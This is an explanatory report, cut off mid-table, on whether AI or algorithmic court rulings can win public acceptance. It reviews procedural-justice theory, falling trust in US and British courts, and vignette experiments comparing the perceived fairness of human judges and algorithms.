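# Can machine rulings gain legitimacy where human judges have lost it?

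## What makes people accept a ruling, and how is that measured?

A machine ruling is an authoritative decision about a person or dispute in which an algorithm or AI system determines the outcome, such as whether a shop owes a customer a refund or whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. In a hybrid decision, a machine recommends or drafts the result and a human reviews and issues it. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) note in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that some US states already use hybrid decisions in criminal sentencing, where an algorithm recommends and a judge decides. As early as 1977, the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato considered whether computers could replace judges altogether, and thought that the public might find them more impartial.

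That prospect becomes more attractive when people lose faith in their judges. Whether it is realistic depends on what makes people accept a ruling, especially those who lose, since winners seldom need persuading. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied this since the 1970s as procedural justice, which is the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from who wins.

### Why losers accept rulings

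*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews the line of research that the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began. Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine disputes and judge several procedures for settling them. The descriptions left out words such as "judge" and "lawyer". The procedures differed in how much they gave the parties of process control, which is power over the evidence and arguments the decider hears, and decision control, which is power over the outcome. Parties who bargain keep both, while those in mediation give up some process control but keep decision control. In an adversarial trial they give up decision control but keep process control, and in an inquisitorial trial, in its ideal form, they give up both. A strong majority of the students rated the adversarial procedure the fairest, and later researchers found the same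 preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts. In Asian countries, opinion is divided between the adversarial model and mediation. People seem willing to let a stranger decide, provided they can present their own case.

MacCoun helped evaluate a New Jersey programme and found the same preference among people with money at stake. In the 1980s the state began sending car-accident claims of up to $15,000 to a short, informal, non-binding arbitration hearing, hoping to spare the courts some trials. But few such cases had ever gone to trial, since most settled privately. Under the programme, the share of private settlements fell from 92% to 45%, and cases took longer to finish. Both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving on costs.

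Perceived fairness matters even to people who lose. In a 1993 study that MacCoun summarises, Lind and colleagues looked at civil litigants in federal courts in nine states, who could accept or reject an arbitrator's award. The litigants' perception of the procedure's fairness predicted acceptance better than the size of the award did. The standardised coefficients, which put different influences on one scale, were 0.47 for fairness and 0.20 for award size. Even criminal defendants with long prison sentences view the authorities more favourably when they think the process is honest and unbiased.

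However, when people are already certain of the right answer, a good procedure may not make them accept a different one. Skitka and Houston gave participants independent evidence that a defendant was innocent, and those participants called a conviction unfair however properly the trial had gone. There is no obvious reason why a machine's procedure would do better.

### What counts as a fair procedure

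The usual list has four elements. Voice is the chance to tell one's side before the decision. Neutrality means that the decider applies the rules evenly. Respect covers courtesy and regard for a person's rights. Trustworthy motives refers to the belief that the decider is trying to do right by the people involved. Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, groups voice and neutrality as fair decision making, and respect and trustworthy motives as fair interpersonal treatment. A machine's strengths are mostly in the first group, since a program can take in a statement and apply one rule to every case. It is harder to see what it would mean for a program to be courteous or have good intentions.

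These four condense longer lists. The same psychologist, Tom Tyler, had earlier interviewed 652 people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. In *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), he reported seven judgments that independently shaped whether they felt fairly treated: how hard the authorities tried to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the opportunity for representation, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and the absence of bias. Consistency is not among the seven, although Tyler tested it and four earlier studies had ranked it first, possibly because a single litigant rarely sees how other people's cases came out. If so, treating like cases alike, which a machine can offer most easily, may do little to make the people it rules on feel fairly treated. The chance to correct errors did matter, but it depends on whether someone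 builds an appeal process around the machine.

### Influence or standing?

Researchers disagree about why these elements matter. Thibaut and Walker gave an instrumental explanation, in which people value fair procedures because they tend to produce fair outcomes. Litigants who have to give up control over the decision therefore still want to influence what the decider hears. In the late 1980s Tyler and the psychologist Allan Lind proposed a relational explanation, in which people learn where they stand in the group from how an authority treats them, and care about that standing for its own sake. The relational account now dominates. Tyler told a UVA Law interviewer that Thibaut and Walker might not recognise the field they had created, because the idea of fair process had widened so much to include respect, dignity and benevolent intentions.

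Several findings support the relational side. Chen and colleagues point out that people may call a process fair because they had their say, even when their words had little influence on the decider. Among injury litigants in three US counties, dignified treatment explained more of the variation in satisfaction than the length or cost of the case. MacCoun also describes experiments in which fair procedure had a stronger effect when people identified with the group and, though not in every study, when the authority belonged to their group. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* attributes most of the effect on courts' legitimacy to whether judges seem trustworthy and concerned about the public, and less to whether they decide neutrally and let people have their say.

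An accurate machine judge that hears both sides lacks nothing important if the instrumental account is right, but on the relational account it lacks what matters most, because a computer is not a member of the community and cannot confer standing. Chen and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing to experiments in which people follow social rules with computers even while knowing that the rules do not apply. For instance, people rate a computer more gently when the computer itself requests the rating. Such habits might carry over to a hearing before a machine, but being polite to a machine is different from feeling that it has acknowledged one's case, which the relational account requires.

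### Legitimacy, trust, preference and compliance

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decider has the right to rule and that they ought to obey it. A decider has justified legitimacy if it really has that right, whatever people believe. Trust, preference and compliance are separate concepts, though writers often substitute one for another. In the table below, the trust question is based on one from Gallup's polls of Americans, and the procedural justice question is based on Tyler's Chicago interviews. The legitimacy and preference questions are illustrative examples.

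| Concept | What it concerns | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural justice | How the authority reached its decision | How much opportunity did you have to present your case before the decision? |
| Perceived legitimacy | The right to rule, as people see it | Do you agree that people should obey the court even when they think it wrong? |
| Trust | Confidence that the decider will act well | How much trust and confidence do you have in the judicial branch: a great deal, a fair amount, not very much, or none at all? |
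| Preference | Which decider a person would choose | Would you rather have a judge or an algorithm decide this case? |
| Compliance | What a person does afterwards | Did the person pay the fine or follow the order? |
| Justified legitimacy | Whether the decider has the right to rule | No survey item; it takes an argument about law, accuracy and accountability |

These measures can give different results. Someone may prefer a human judge and still obey a machine, or distrust a court and obey it out of fear of the police. In Tyler and Huo's survey of Californians, which MacCoun reports, respondents' trust in the authority's motives and their judgment of how fairly it treated them predicted whether they accepted a decision (coefficients of 0.46 and 0.32). The same two judgments barely predicted whether they complied (0.12 and 0.06). Tyler and Huo's explanation was that the threat of force can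 secure compliance without acceptance. An experiment in which participants say they would accept a machine's ruling is therefore weak evidence that they would obey one.

It is also not settled that fair procedure produces legitimacy. The political scientist James Gibson argued the reverse, that people who already believe in an institution see its procedures as fair. In a 1987 national survey, Gibson found a correlation of 0.42 between procedural fairness and legitimacy and one of 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance, but almost none (0.05) between fairness and acceptance. Tyler and Rasinski replied that if fairness works through legitimacy, the expected correlation between fairness and acceptance is 0.42 × 0.15, or about 0.06, very close to Gibson's figure. The reply is reasonable, but the same product would appear if legitimacy caused both perceived fairness and acceptance. MacCoun concludes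 that the influence almost certainly runs in both directions. To the extent that Gibson was right, a machine installed by a discredited court will look unfair however well it is designed.

MacCoun, too, worries about the gap between perceived and justified legitimacy, because people who respond so strongly to a respectful hearing can be manipulated by an authority that offers courtesy in place of justice. International polling gives a reason for similar caution. Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026) reports that median confidence in the courts in 2025 was 53% in autocracies and 45% in electoral democracies, which hold real elections but have weaker checks on power than liberal democracies. Some people in autocracies may be afraid to answer honestly, but even if every answer were sincere, the figures would not show that autocratic courts deserve the greater confidence.

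### How confidence in American courts fell

The United States is the clearest case of a rich democracy whose people have lost confidence in their judges. In 2024, a record low of 35% of Americans had confidence in the judicial system and courts, according to Gallup's *Americans Pass Judgment on Their Courts* (2024). That was 24 points lower than four years earlier and 20 points below the median for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The few countries with steeper falls over a similar period include Myanmar around its return to military rule and Venezuela during its economic collapse. For the first time, confidence was below 50% both among Americans who approved of the country's leadership and among those who disapproved.

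Gallup's later readings come from different questions, so they do not extend that series, but they also show a decline. Trust in the federal judicial branch was 80% in 1999 and 49% in 2025. In September 2026 it reached a new low, with 54% of Americans reporting little or no trust (Lotz, 2026, *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS*). Among Democrats, trust had fallen from 58% in 2020 to 23%. In October, *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reported record lows for all three branches of government, which suggests that not all of the loss is about judges. Approval of the Supreme Court's work also fell to a record low, 33%, in July 2026, but Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026) found that a steep drop among Republicans was responsible. Democrats account for most of the fall in trust, so the two questions evidently do not measure the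 same thing.

Across the countries that Gallup surveys, median confidence in courts is 52%, higher than twenty years ago. The United States, Britain and France are exceptions because people there are losing faith in many of their institutions.

### Which failings could a machine remedy?

People lose trust in judges for different reasons, and machines are more relevant to some than to others. In Britain, confidence in the courts fell 12 points in 2025, to 57%, amid record backlogs, long delays and accusations of "two-tier" justice, according to Gallup's *Britons' Trust in Courts and Police Declines* (2025). Of these problems, machines could most clearly reduce delay, since software can decide many cases at once, although part of the British delay comes from crumbling court buildings.

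Machines could only partly remedy incompetence. They could prevent errors in cases with a checkable answer, such as the amount of a benefit, but much legal language is open to interpretation, and many cases require value judgments. Chen and colleagues note that even simple statistical models have beaten lawyers at predicting US Supreme Court decisions. But predicting what judges will do is different from deciding well, and a model that predicts their decisions perfectly will repeat their mistakes.

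Software cannot take a bribe, but the people who commission it, configure it and enter the facts can, so a machine removes one opportunity for corruption and creates others. D'Amato expected computers to ignore race and wealth "unless programmed to be biased", but a system that learns from biased past decisions will reproduce their bias even if nobody programs it deliberately. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Building Trust in AI through Justice* gives the example of COMPAS, a program that some US jurisdictions use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and which wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. One advantage of an algorithm over a judge is that outsiders can test it on thousands of cases, if its owner lets them.

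Political capture is the hardest failing to fix with machine rulings, because a government that can pack a court can also choose the court's software. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on judicial independence, has warned that a biased system for allocating cases could send suits against the government to pro-government judges. Machine rulings face another difficulty in the United States, where Gallup connects the recent falls in confidence with the criminal cases against Donald Trump and the ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion. A machine would have to decide those questions too, and a large part of the country would think it wrong whichever way it ruled.

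### Two rival predictions

There are two opposed hypotheses about how distrust of judges affects people's acceptance of machine rulings. The substitution hypothesis is that distrust of human officials makes people more willing to accept machine rulings. D'Amato gave an early form of it when he remarked that at least some of the public believes judges cannot escape their prejudices or their privileged class, whereas a computer has no class. The spillover hypothesis is that distrust of an institution extends to the machines it runs. Someone who thinks a court is rigged has some reason to think its software is rigged too, since the same officials buy it and act on its results.

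As distrust of the courts rises, acceptance of machine rulings should rise under the substitution hypothesis and fall under the spillover hypothesis. Testing this requires comparing how people who trust the courts and people who distrust them rate the machine itself, which surveys in several countries allow. Comparing the gap between the judge's rating and the machine's can mislead. Suppose that people who trust the courts rate a judge's ruling at 6 out of 7 for fairness and a machine's at 4, while people who distrust the courts rate both at 3. The gap disappears among the distrustful, which looks like substitution, but they rate the machine lower than the trusting do, as spillover predicts.

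Much also depends on whom people see behind the machine. A machine can more plausibly substitute for a distrusted court if it looks independent of that court, but then its maker's reputation matters too. According to Gallup's *June Wave 1 Final Topline* (2026), 27% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the Supreme Court in June 2026, compared with 17% for the criminal justice system and 20% for large technology companies, the likeliest builders of a machine judge.

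Most of the evidence on machine rulings comes from vignette experiments, in which participants judge a described case and researchers vary its details. Chen and colleagues, for example, described a consumer dispute, a bail decision or a criminal sentencing to a large sample of Americans. They varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether the reasoning was open to interpretation. Because participants are randomly assigned a version, a difference in average ratings between versions measures the effect of the detail that changed. The fairness gap is one such difference. It measures how much fairer participants rate a decision made by a human than the same decision made by a machine.

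Researchers cannot assign distrust at random. Participants arrive with it, along with their politics and past dealings with the law, so even in an experiment, a link between distrust and acceptance of machines is only a correlation. Participants also judge somebody else's case and have nothing at stake. MacCoun defends such simulations by noting that the fair-process effect has also appeared in dozens of real settings, from traffic stops to federal arbitration. But the authority in those settings was human, so they don't show how well answers about an imagined machine judge carry over to a real one.

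## Do people find a machine's ruling as fair as a human judge's?

In most experiments about courts, people rate a machine's ruling as somewhat less fair than the same ruling by a human judge, or trust the machine somewhat less. Research on algorithms in other settings is more mixed. *Algorithms in the court* cites some studies in which people found algorithms less fair than humans, for instance because algorithms lack intuition, and others in which how fair they seemed depended on the task.

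The cause of the fairness gap matters more than its exact size. If people rate machines as less fair because they doubt the machines' accuracy, the gap could close as machines improve, but greater accuracy will not help much if people want a human being to listen to them.

### Refunds, bail and prison sentences

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 Americans from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race and politics. Each participant read one story about a man named John Smith. In the refund story, John thinks his new $2,500 camera has a smudge on the lens, and he takes the retailer to arbitration. In the bail story, police have found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asks to stay out of jail until his trial. In the sentencing story, he has pleaded guilty to manslaughter after robbing a bank and waving a gun at a teller,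 who died of a heart attack. John always loses, getting no refund, no bail, or the maximum sentence of fifteen years.

The stories also differed in who decided, whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. The researchers described both the human and the algorithm as highly accurate. When the algorithm held a hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. When the reasoning was easy to follow, the human or algorithm used a flowchart, so John could find out how much each factor had counted. Otherwise the process was too complex to describe in simple terms. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the procedure was fair.

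On average, participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. The human's average ratings were 3.59 for the refund ruling, 4.63 for bail and 4.97 for sentencing, and the algorithm's were 3.24, 4.22 and 4.42. Chen and colleagues had thought it plausible that people would accept a machine more easily for a refund, which depends on a physical fact, than for a prison sentence, which involves blame and much higher stakes. The gap did not differ significantly between the cases, but the experiment was too small to rule out a difference. The estimated gap grew with the stakes, from 0.35 for refunds to 0.56 for sentencing, and the true gap in sentencing could be two-thirds of a point larger than in refunds or a quarter of a point smaller.

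The type of case affected fairness ratings much more than whether a human or a machine decided it. Participants rated a machine that sent John to prison for fifteen years as fairer than a human arbitrator who denied him a refund. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. Another possible explanation is that participants sympathised more with John when he was a customer than when he was a bank robber.

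In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. This time the gap was 0.58 points, about a tenth of the length of the scale and about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant who read about a judge will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen participant who read about a machine only about 59% of the time.

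### What is a hearing before a machine worth?

In both experiments, a hearing raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points, and so did reasoning that John could follow. Because ratings rose for the machine as well as the human judge, Chen and colleagues propose "algorithmic offsetting", which means making up for the fairness gap by giving people a better procedure before a machine than they would get before a human. The table shows average ratings in the 2021 bail experiment, calculated from the researchers' regression estimates. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

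| Procedure | Human judge | Algorithm | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Reasoning easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

Holding a hearing raises the algorithm's fairness rating from 4.08 to 4.30, which closes a little under half of the gap with a judge who decides from the file, rated 4.59. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between an algorithm that holds a hearing and gives easy-to-follow reasoning and a judge who does neither. Adding up the separate effects puts both at about 4.4.

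However, this compares a machine that holds a hearing with a judge who doesn't. When both hold one, the estimated gap is 0.65, slightly wider than when neither does. A hearing therefore makes the machine seem fairer, but doesn't help it catch up with a judge who also holds one. The offsetting effect is most relevant where people now get a decision without a hearing. Chen and colleagues argue that machine hearings may be cheap enough to offer in such cases. They also concede that a cynical designer could exploit their result by staging long hearings that never change the outcome or by giving soothing but false explanations.

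People probably value a hearing before a machine, but less than one before a judge. The researchers conclude instead that people value the two about equally, because the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment. In 2020, a hearing added 0.47 points to the human's rating and 0.13 to the algorithm's. In 2021, it added 0.36 and 0.23. But the machine's hearing added less both times, and combining the experiments, with more weight on the larger one, gives it a disadvantage of about 0.17 points, which is on the border of significance. The effect of a hearing may also be larger than measured for both the judge and the machine, because about a fifth of the participants could not correctly recall whether John had had one.

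### Accuracy or voice?

After the fairness question, Chen and colleagues asked about four beliefs that might explain the gap: whether the decider had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, how often it decided correctly, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to put his case. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in the 2021 experiment each belief explained. If beliefs about accuracy explained the whole gap, for example, people who thought the judge and the algorithm equally accurate would rate them equally fair.

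Accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding John's perspective for 12%, and voice for only 2%. The remaining 30% or so is unexplained. So people seem to rate the machine lower mainly because they expect it to be less accurate and thorough, and much less because John has no human to speak to.

If this is right, it supports the instrumental account of procedural justice, which stresses good outcomes, over the relational one, which stresses standing. It is also encouraging for anyone who wants to build a machine judge, because accuracy can improve, and in some fields developers can demonstrate it. Chen and colleagues think the gap could vanish or even reverse in cases that have a checkable right answer, if algorithms prove better at finding it.

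This finding calls for caution because the researchers assigned the judge and the algorithm at random but could not do the same with beliefs about accuracy. They acknowledge that their analysis depends on a strong assumption that nobody can check. Participants also answered the fairness question first, so those who had just called the algorithm unfair might have rated it as less accurate to be consistent. In that case, their views on fairness would have influenced their views on accuracy, rather than the reverse.

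Participants had to guess how John felt when answering the voice question, but gave their own beliefs when answering the accuracy question. None had spoken to a judge or a machine, so none could feel ignored. This kind of experiment is likely to understate how much being heard matters to a defendant.

### Identical decisions with different labels

All of Chen and colleagues' participants read that the decider was very accurate, but those who read about the algorithm still thought it was less accurate than the others thought the human was. Perhaps people need to see a machine perform well before they believe that it does. According to *Algorithms in the court*, Kim and Phillips have similarly argued that a robot would have to earn its legitimacy as a moral authority by showing that it can decide fairly.

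Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, came close to testing this, but with loans instead of court cases. They showed 179 American online workers ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of how likely the applicant was to repay. Some participants read that the predictions came from a credit analyst, and others that they came from a statistical model. After each prediction, they learned whether the applicant had repaid. Both groups saw six correct predictions and four wrong ones, so they didn't have to take the source's accuracy on trust.

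Participants nevertheless rated the model as less accurate, less fair, harder to understand and less suitable for use by their own bank. The difference in fairness was 0.33 standard deviations, almost the same as in the 2021 bail experiment. Because there were so few participants, the true figure could be close to zero or as high as 0.6. Still, the model scored worse in all eight comparisons that Mok and colleagues made, and seven of the differences were statistically significant.

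This is a problem for the idea that accuracy will close the gap. Participants saw identical records but thought the machine's was worse. Their beliefs about accuracy seem to depend partly on who they think is deciding, so they may not fully recognize when a machine is more accurate. But this predictor got four cases in ten wrong, and people might rate a machine higher if it visibly outperformed a human. Before participants saw the first wrong prediction, their ratings of the model and the analyst did not differ significantly.

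The experiment also bears on Anthony D'Amato's old hope that the public would find computers more impartial than judges. For half the participants, Mok and colleagues made all the mistakes fall on women. The predictor marked every woman as a bad risk, including the four out of five who went on to repay. After the first biased mistake, participants' ratings of the model fell further than their ratings of the analyst on every question. When the mistakes fell on both men and women, the two drops did not differ significantly. By the end, participants rated an analyst who discriminated about as highly as a model that did not.

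Participants were also more lenient toward the analyst in their written comments. Of the comments the researchers could classify, 25% of those about the analyst contained praise, compared with 6% of those about the model. Two people who had watched the analyst reject every woman described the analyst as fair. The group that saw the model contained more women than the group that saw the analyst (57% against 35%), but men and women did not differ significantly in their answers, so this probably does not explain the result. If people react the same way to courts, a biased judge may lose less trust than an equally biased machine.

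### Cases that call for sympathy

The loan task involves only prediction. Many court cases also involve grief, illness or anger, and people may doubt that a machine can take these into account. Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 1,822 participants in total (*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, 2022).

In the first experiment, 608 American online workers imagined that their marriage had gone cold and they and their partner had agreed to divorce. Some read a simple version in which the couple shared everything equally. Others read a technically complex version, with unequal shares of property, a mortgage and an inheritance, or an emotionally complex one, in which the partner had mental health problems. Participants then learned that either an experienced local judge or a fully automated AI system would decide the case. They rated the judge or the system on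 fairness, lack of bias, trustworthiness and predictability, and the researchers averaged the four ratings into a trust score from 1 to 9.

Trust averaged 6.64 for the human judge and 5.71 for the algorithm. The gap of 0.93 is about an eighth of the scale's length, similar to the gap Chen and colleagues found. Trust in the algorithm was lower still when the case was emotionally complex. Participants were also less willing to take their divorce to a court where an algorithm would decide. Yalcin and colleagues pooled their own experiments in an internal meta-analysis with 3,039 participants, and people again trusted human judges more.

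The effect of emotional complexity may be compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that the gap was much the same for a camera and for a manslaughter sentence, although the two appear to conflict. Yalcin and colleagues kept the type of case constant and changed only its details, which is a cleaner test than comparing a refund with a bank robbery. A modestly larger gap for sentencing is also well within the range consistent with the John Smith data.

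If emotion is the difficulty, a machine that seemed sympathetic might overcome it. In an earlier experiment with clips of a trial, the psychologist Eiichiro Watamura and colleagues found that people trusted a robot judge that showed empathy for the defendant as much as they trusted a human judge, and were as willing to accept its sentence. The display of empathy was apparently enough, whether or not the robot felt any. Such a display could help a badly designed machine gain acceptance as much as a well-designed one.

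Two features of the divorce experiment limit its relevance to courts that have lost public confidence. Yalcin and colleagues described the human judge as experienced and the AI as new, though in place for some time, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for experience over novelty. They also state that they assumed a stable judicial system with no visible dissatisfaction, so their results describe how people compare a machine with judges they have no particular reason to distrust.

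### Mock jurors who hear from both

Two experiments found no preference for the human judge. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, recruited 1,735 and then 1,731 people in Japan, where ordinary citizens sit with professional judges in serious criminal trials and help decide both the verdict and the sentence. Participants read about a murder and the sentences recommended by a veteran judge and by an AI trained on a large body of case law. They then chose between a suspended sentence and prison on a scale from 1 to 8. For half the participants, the judge recommended prison and the AI recommended a suspended sentence. For the other half, the recommendations were reversed.

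The researchers expected people to follow the judge when the defendant deserved some sympathy. In the first experiment, a woman strangled her sleeping husband, either because he regularly beat her or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man killed his mother, either because she was dying of cancer and wanted to die or because he resented her pressure on him to leave the house. The average sentence rating was much lower in the sympathetic versions, falling from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second. But whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no significant difference, even in the sympathetic versions.

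Watamura and colleagues conclude that jurors may give equal weight to a human judge's recommendation and an AI's. The design cannot establish this, because every participant saw two opposed recommendations and there was no comparison group that saw neither. The results would look the same if participants had ignored both and made up their own minds about the killing, which is quite plausible given the strong effect of the circumstances.

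The researchers also excluded anyone who got a factual question about the story wrong, which removed more than half of the participants and left samples of 787 and 860. Those samples are still large enough to detect fairly small effects, so a strong preference for the judge would probably have shown up. A preference for humans did appear in some conditions of an earlier study by Hayashi and colleagues, which Watamura and colleagues describe. Citizens asked to sentence a defendant in a robbery and killing followed the requests of both human experts and an AI, but relied more on the human experts when they wanted a heavier sentence in the more serious decisions.

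As jurors, these participants received advice from the AI but made the decision themselves, and nobody asked them whether they thought the AI was fair. People may be willing to consider a machine's opinion but still object to it making the final decision.

### Fairness and deterrence

People might also think a machine is less fair but more effective. In *Perceptions of Justice*, Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024) looked at whether people expect a punishment to deter others more when an AI imposes it. Students recruited a convenience sample of 209 participants from among their fellow students, friends and relatives. Each participant read about a dog owner who refused to clean up after the dog and received two hours of community service, or about someone who burned ten hectares of old forest by setting fire to dry grass and received a year in prison. Either a judge or an AI program had imposed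 the punishment.

In the dog owner's case, participants rated deterrence at 5.07 out of 7 when the AI decided and 3.84 when the judge did. In the fire case, the judge's rating was slightly higher, 4.37 against 3.94, but the difference was not significant. Grolleau and colleagues suggest that a consistent, automatic penalty seems well suited to a minor offence, while people expect a human to express society's condemnation of a serious one. They call this speculation because they collected no data on it.

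The AI's advantage in deterrence did not come from seeming fairer. For the dog owner, the average fairness ratings were almost the same, 5.61 for the AI and 5.57 for the judge. The fairness gap may disappear for small, standard penalties, but only 93 people read that story, and a sample that small could easily miss a gap of the size Chen and colleagues found. The question also differed from theirs, asking whether the punishment was just rather than whether the procedure was, and two hours of cleaning pavements seems a reasonable punishment whoever orders it.

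The random assignment also worked poorly. Among those who read about the fire, the AI group was on average 13 years older than the judge group, which weakens any comparison between them. The dog-waste result is more interesting as a warning to measure fear and acceptance separately. People might fear a machine that never overlooks an offence more than they fear a judge, without accepting its right to punish.

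### Is the machine just unfamiliar?

So far, doubts about accuracy and about sympathy both seem to contribute to the gap. A rival explanation is that these doubts have little to do with machines as such, and that people may rate any unconventional decider as less fair. In courts, the unconventional decider is the machine. If so, the fairness gap is a temporary effect of novelty.

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this idea in two studies with a total of 1,199 participants, one about university admissions and one about checking the quality of loudspeakers. In the admissions study, 594 Americans read about a college that normally used either human admissions officers or an algorithm. To make this method seem well established, the researchers told participants that the college had used it for ten years, that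 85% of other colleges used it too, and that the system depended on it. Participants then read about a test in which either the human or the algorithm had to go through 100 old applications and pick out the 30 students who had failed to graduate, and missed 16. They rated how serious the mistake was and how much it worried them, from 1 to 6.

When humans were the normal method, participants rated the algorithm's mistake at 5.01 and the human's identical mistake at 4.23, a difference of 0.78. When a few sentences described the algorithm as the normal method instead, the difference fell to 0.31, a reduction in bias of about 60%. Across the two studies, changing which method was normal had an even stronger effect on recommendations for the future. When algorithms were the normal method, participants became biased against a human who had made mistakes.

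Convention matters, but its effect is less encouraging for machines than the headline result. The gap narrowed mostly because people judged the human's mistake more harshly when the algorithm was conventional. Their rating of the human's mistake went from 4.23 to 4.60, while their rating of the algorithm's mistake barely improved, from 5.01 to 4.91. If courts followed the same pattern, years of machine rulings would make people less forgiving of judges' mistakes without making them much more forgiving of machines'.

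The court experiments fit the convention explanation only in part. It can account for the fairly stable gap across refunds, bail and sentencing, since humans normally decide all three. It cannot explain why Yalcin and colleagues found less trust in the algorithm for emotionally complex divorces, since human judges are just as normal in simple ones. It also doesn't easily explain why participants in the loan experiment preferred the analyst, since lenders have long used statistical models to assess borrowers, though some participants may not have known how common such models are. Nor does it explain why people thought an AI would be a better deterrent than a judge when it punished dog owners but not when it punished arsonists, since both uses of AI are equally unconventional.

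Tariq and colleagues studied reactions to mistakes in admissions and manufacturing. Nobody has shown that a paragraph of background could have the same effect for a criminal court, where almost everyone knows that judges are human. Novelty probably explains a substantial part of the fairness gap, but not all of it. To that extent, a government could win acceptance for machine rulings by introducing them and waiting for people to get used to them, but acceptance out of habit is no evidence that the machine deserves its authority.

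### What imagined cases leave out

Participants in these experiments had nothing at stake, apart from a small bonus that Mok and colleagues paid for accurate answers. Having so little at stake could bias the results in either direction. A real defendant might treat the use of a machine as grounds for complaint, and so find the ruling much less fair than a detached reader does. But some people might find it less humiliating to lose to a machine than to a judge who has looked at them and disbelieved them.

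Yalcin and colleagues expect courts to give machines small, uncontested claims first, often from people who have no lawyer, but most of the experiments concern divorce, bail, murder or manslaughter. The camera refund is closest to the expected use, though John's claim was contested, and it produced the smallest estimated gap of the three John Smith stories. Studies of dramatic cases may exaggerate how much people would resist a machine that decides small claims.

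None of the experiments measured perceived legitimacy directly. Participants rated fairness, trust, accuracy, deterrence or the seriousness of mistakes, and Yalcin and colleagues asked about willingness to go to court. The main questions did not cover whether John, or the divorcing couple, ought to obey the machine. Judgments of fairness and acceptance of authority only partly go together, so a half-point gap in fairness may mean a much smaller gap in acceptance, or possibly a larger one.

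The participants came from the United States, Japan and, in the deterrence study, France. These are rich countries whose courts work reasonably well, even where confidence in them has fallen. Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other legal cultures. People who have to bribe a judge to get a hearing would be comparing the machine with a very different judge from the experienced, highly accurate one in the John Smith stories. Watamura and colleagues point out that journals may be more likely to publish studies that find aversion to algorithms than studies that don't, so the published gap could be larger than the true one.

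Finally, the machines in the older vignettes are out of date. Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT made talking to an AI common. Their participants imagined an algorithm that turned speech into text and then judged it in some unspecified way. A current system could ask John questions, respond to his answers and explain its decision in ordinary language. This might shrink the gap by making the machine seem more thorough and attentive, or widen it, since people who use such systems have seen them make confident mistakes.

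The newer studies do not show whether the gap had shrunk by 2025 or 2026, because neither repeated Chen and colleagues' fairness question. Watamura and colleagues (2025), using data from December 2023, found no preference for the judge and mention familiarity with ChatGPT as a possible reason, but they measured the influence of a recommendation, not the fairness of a ruling. Tariq and colleagues (2025) found that people still judged an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a human's, even when the algorithm was the established method.

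## Do human supervision and stated reasons make machine rulings more acceptable?

The machines in the John Smith and divorce stories decided alone, which governments often forbid for important decisions. European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) found 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Public authorities must also often give written reasons for their decisions, and a machine's ruling could include reasons too.

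Human supervision and stated reasons can both exist in name only. A reviewer may sign whatever the machine produces, and a letter may cite "the applicable regulations" without explaining anything. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Germany tested both real and nominal versions of these safeguards.

### How much human involvement do people want?

For *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) recruited 1,598 Americans from an online work platform. Each participant read about three decisions that depend on a forecast: which parts of a city are at risk of violent crime, which applicants a school should admit, and where refugees are most likely to find work. Participants did not learn how any case came out.

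The researchers varied how involved a human official was in the decision. In one version, the official analysed the case and decided without a computer. In the high-involvement version, a computer made a prediction, but the official always analysed the case separately before deciding. In the low-involvement version, the official had the final say but usually relied on the computer alone. In the last version, the computer decided and nobody could override it. Participants rated fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7.

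| Procedure | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | Average fairness | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Machine with high human involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Machine with low human involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 | 5.01 |
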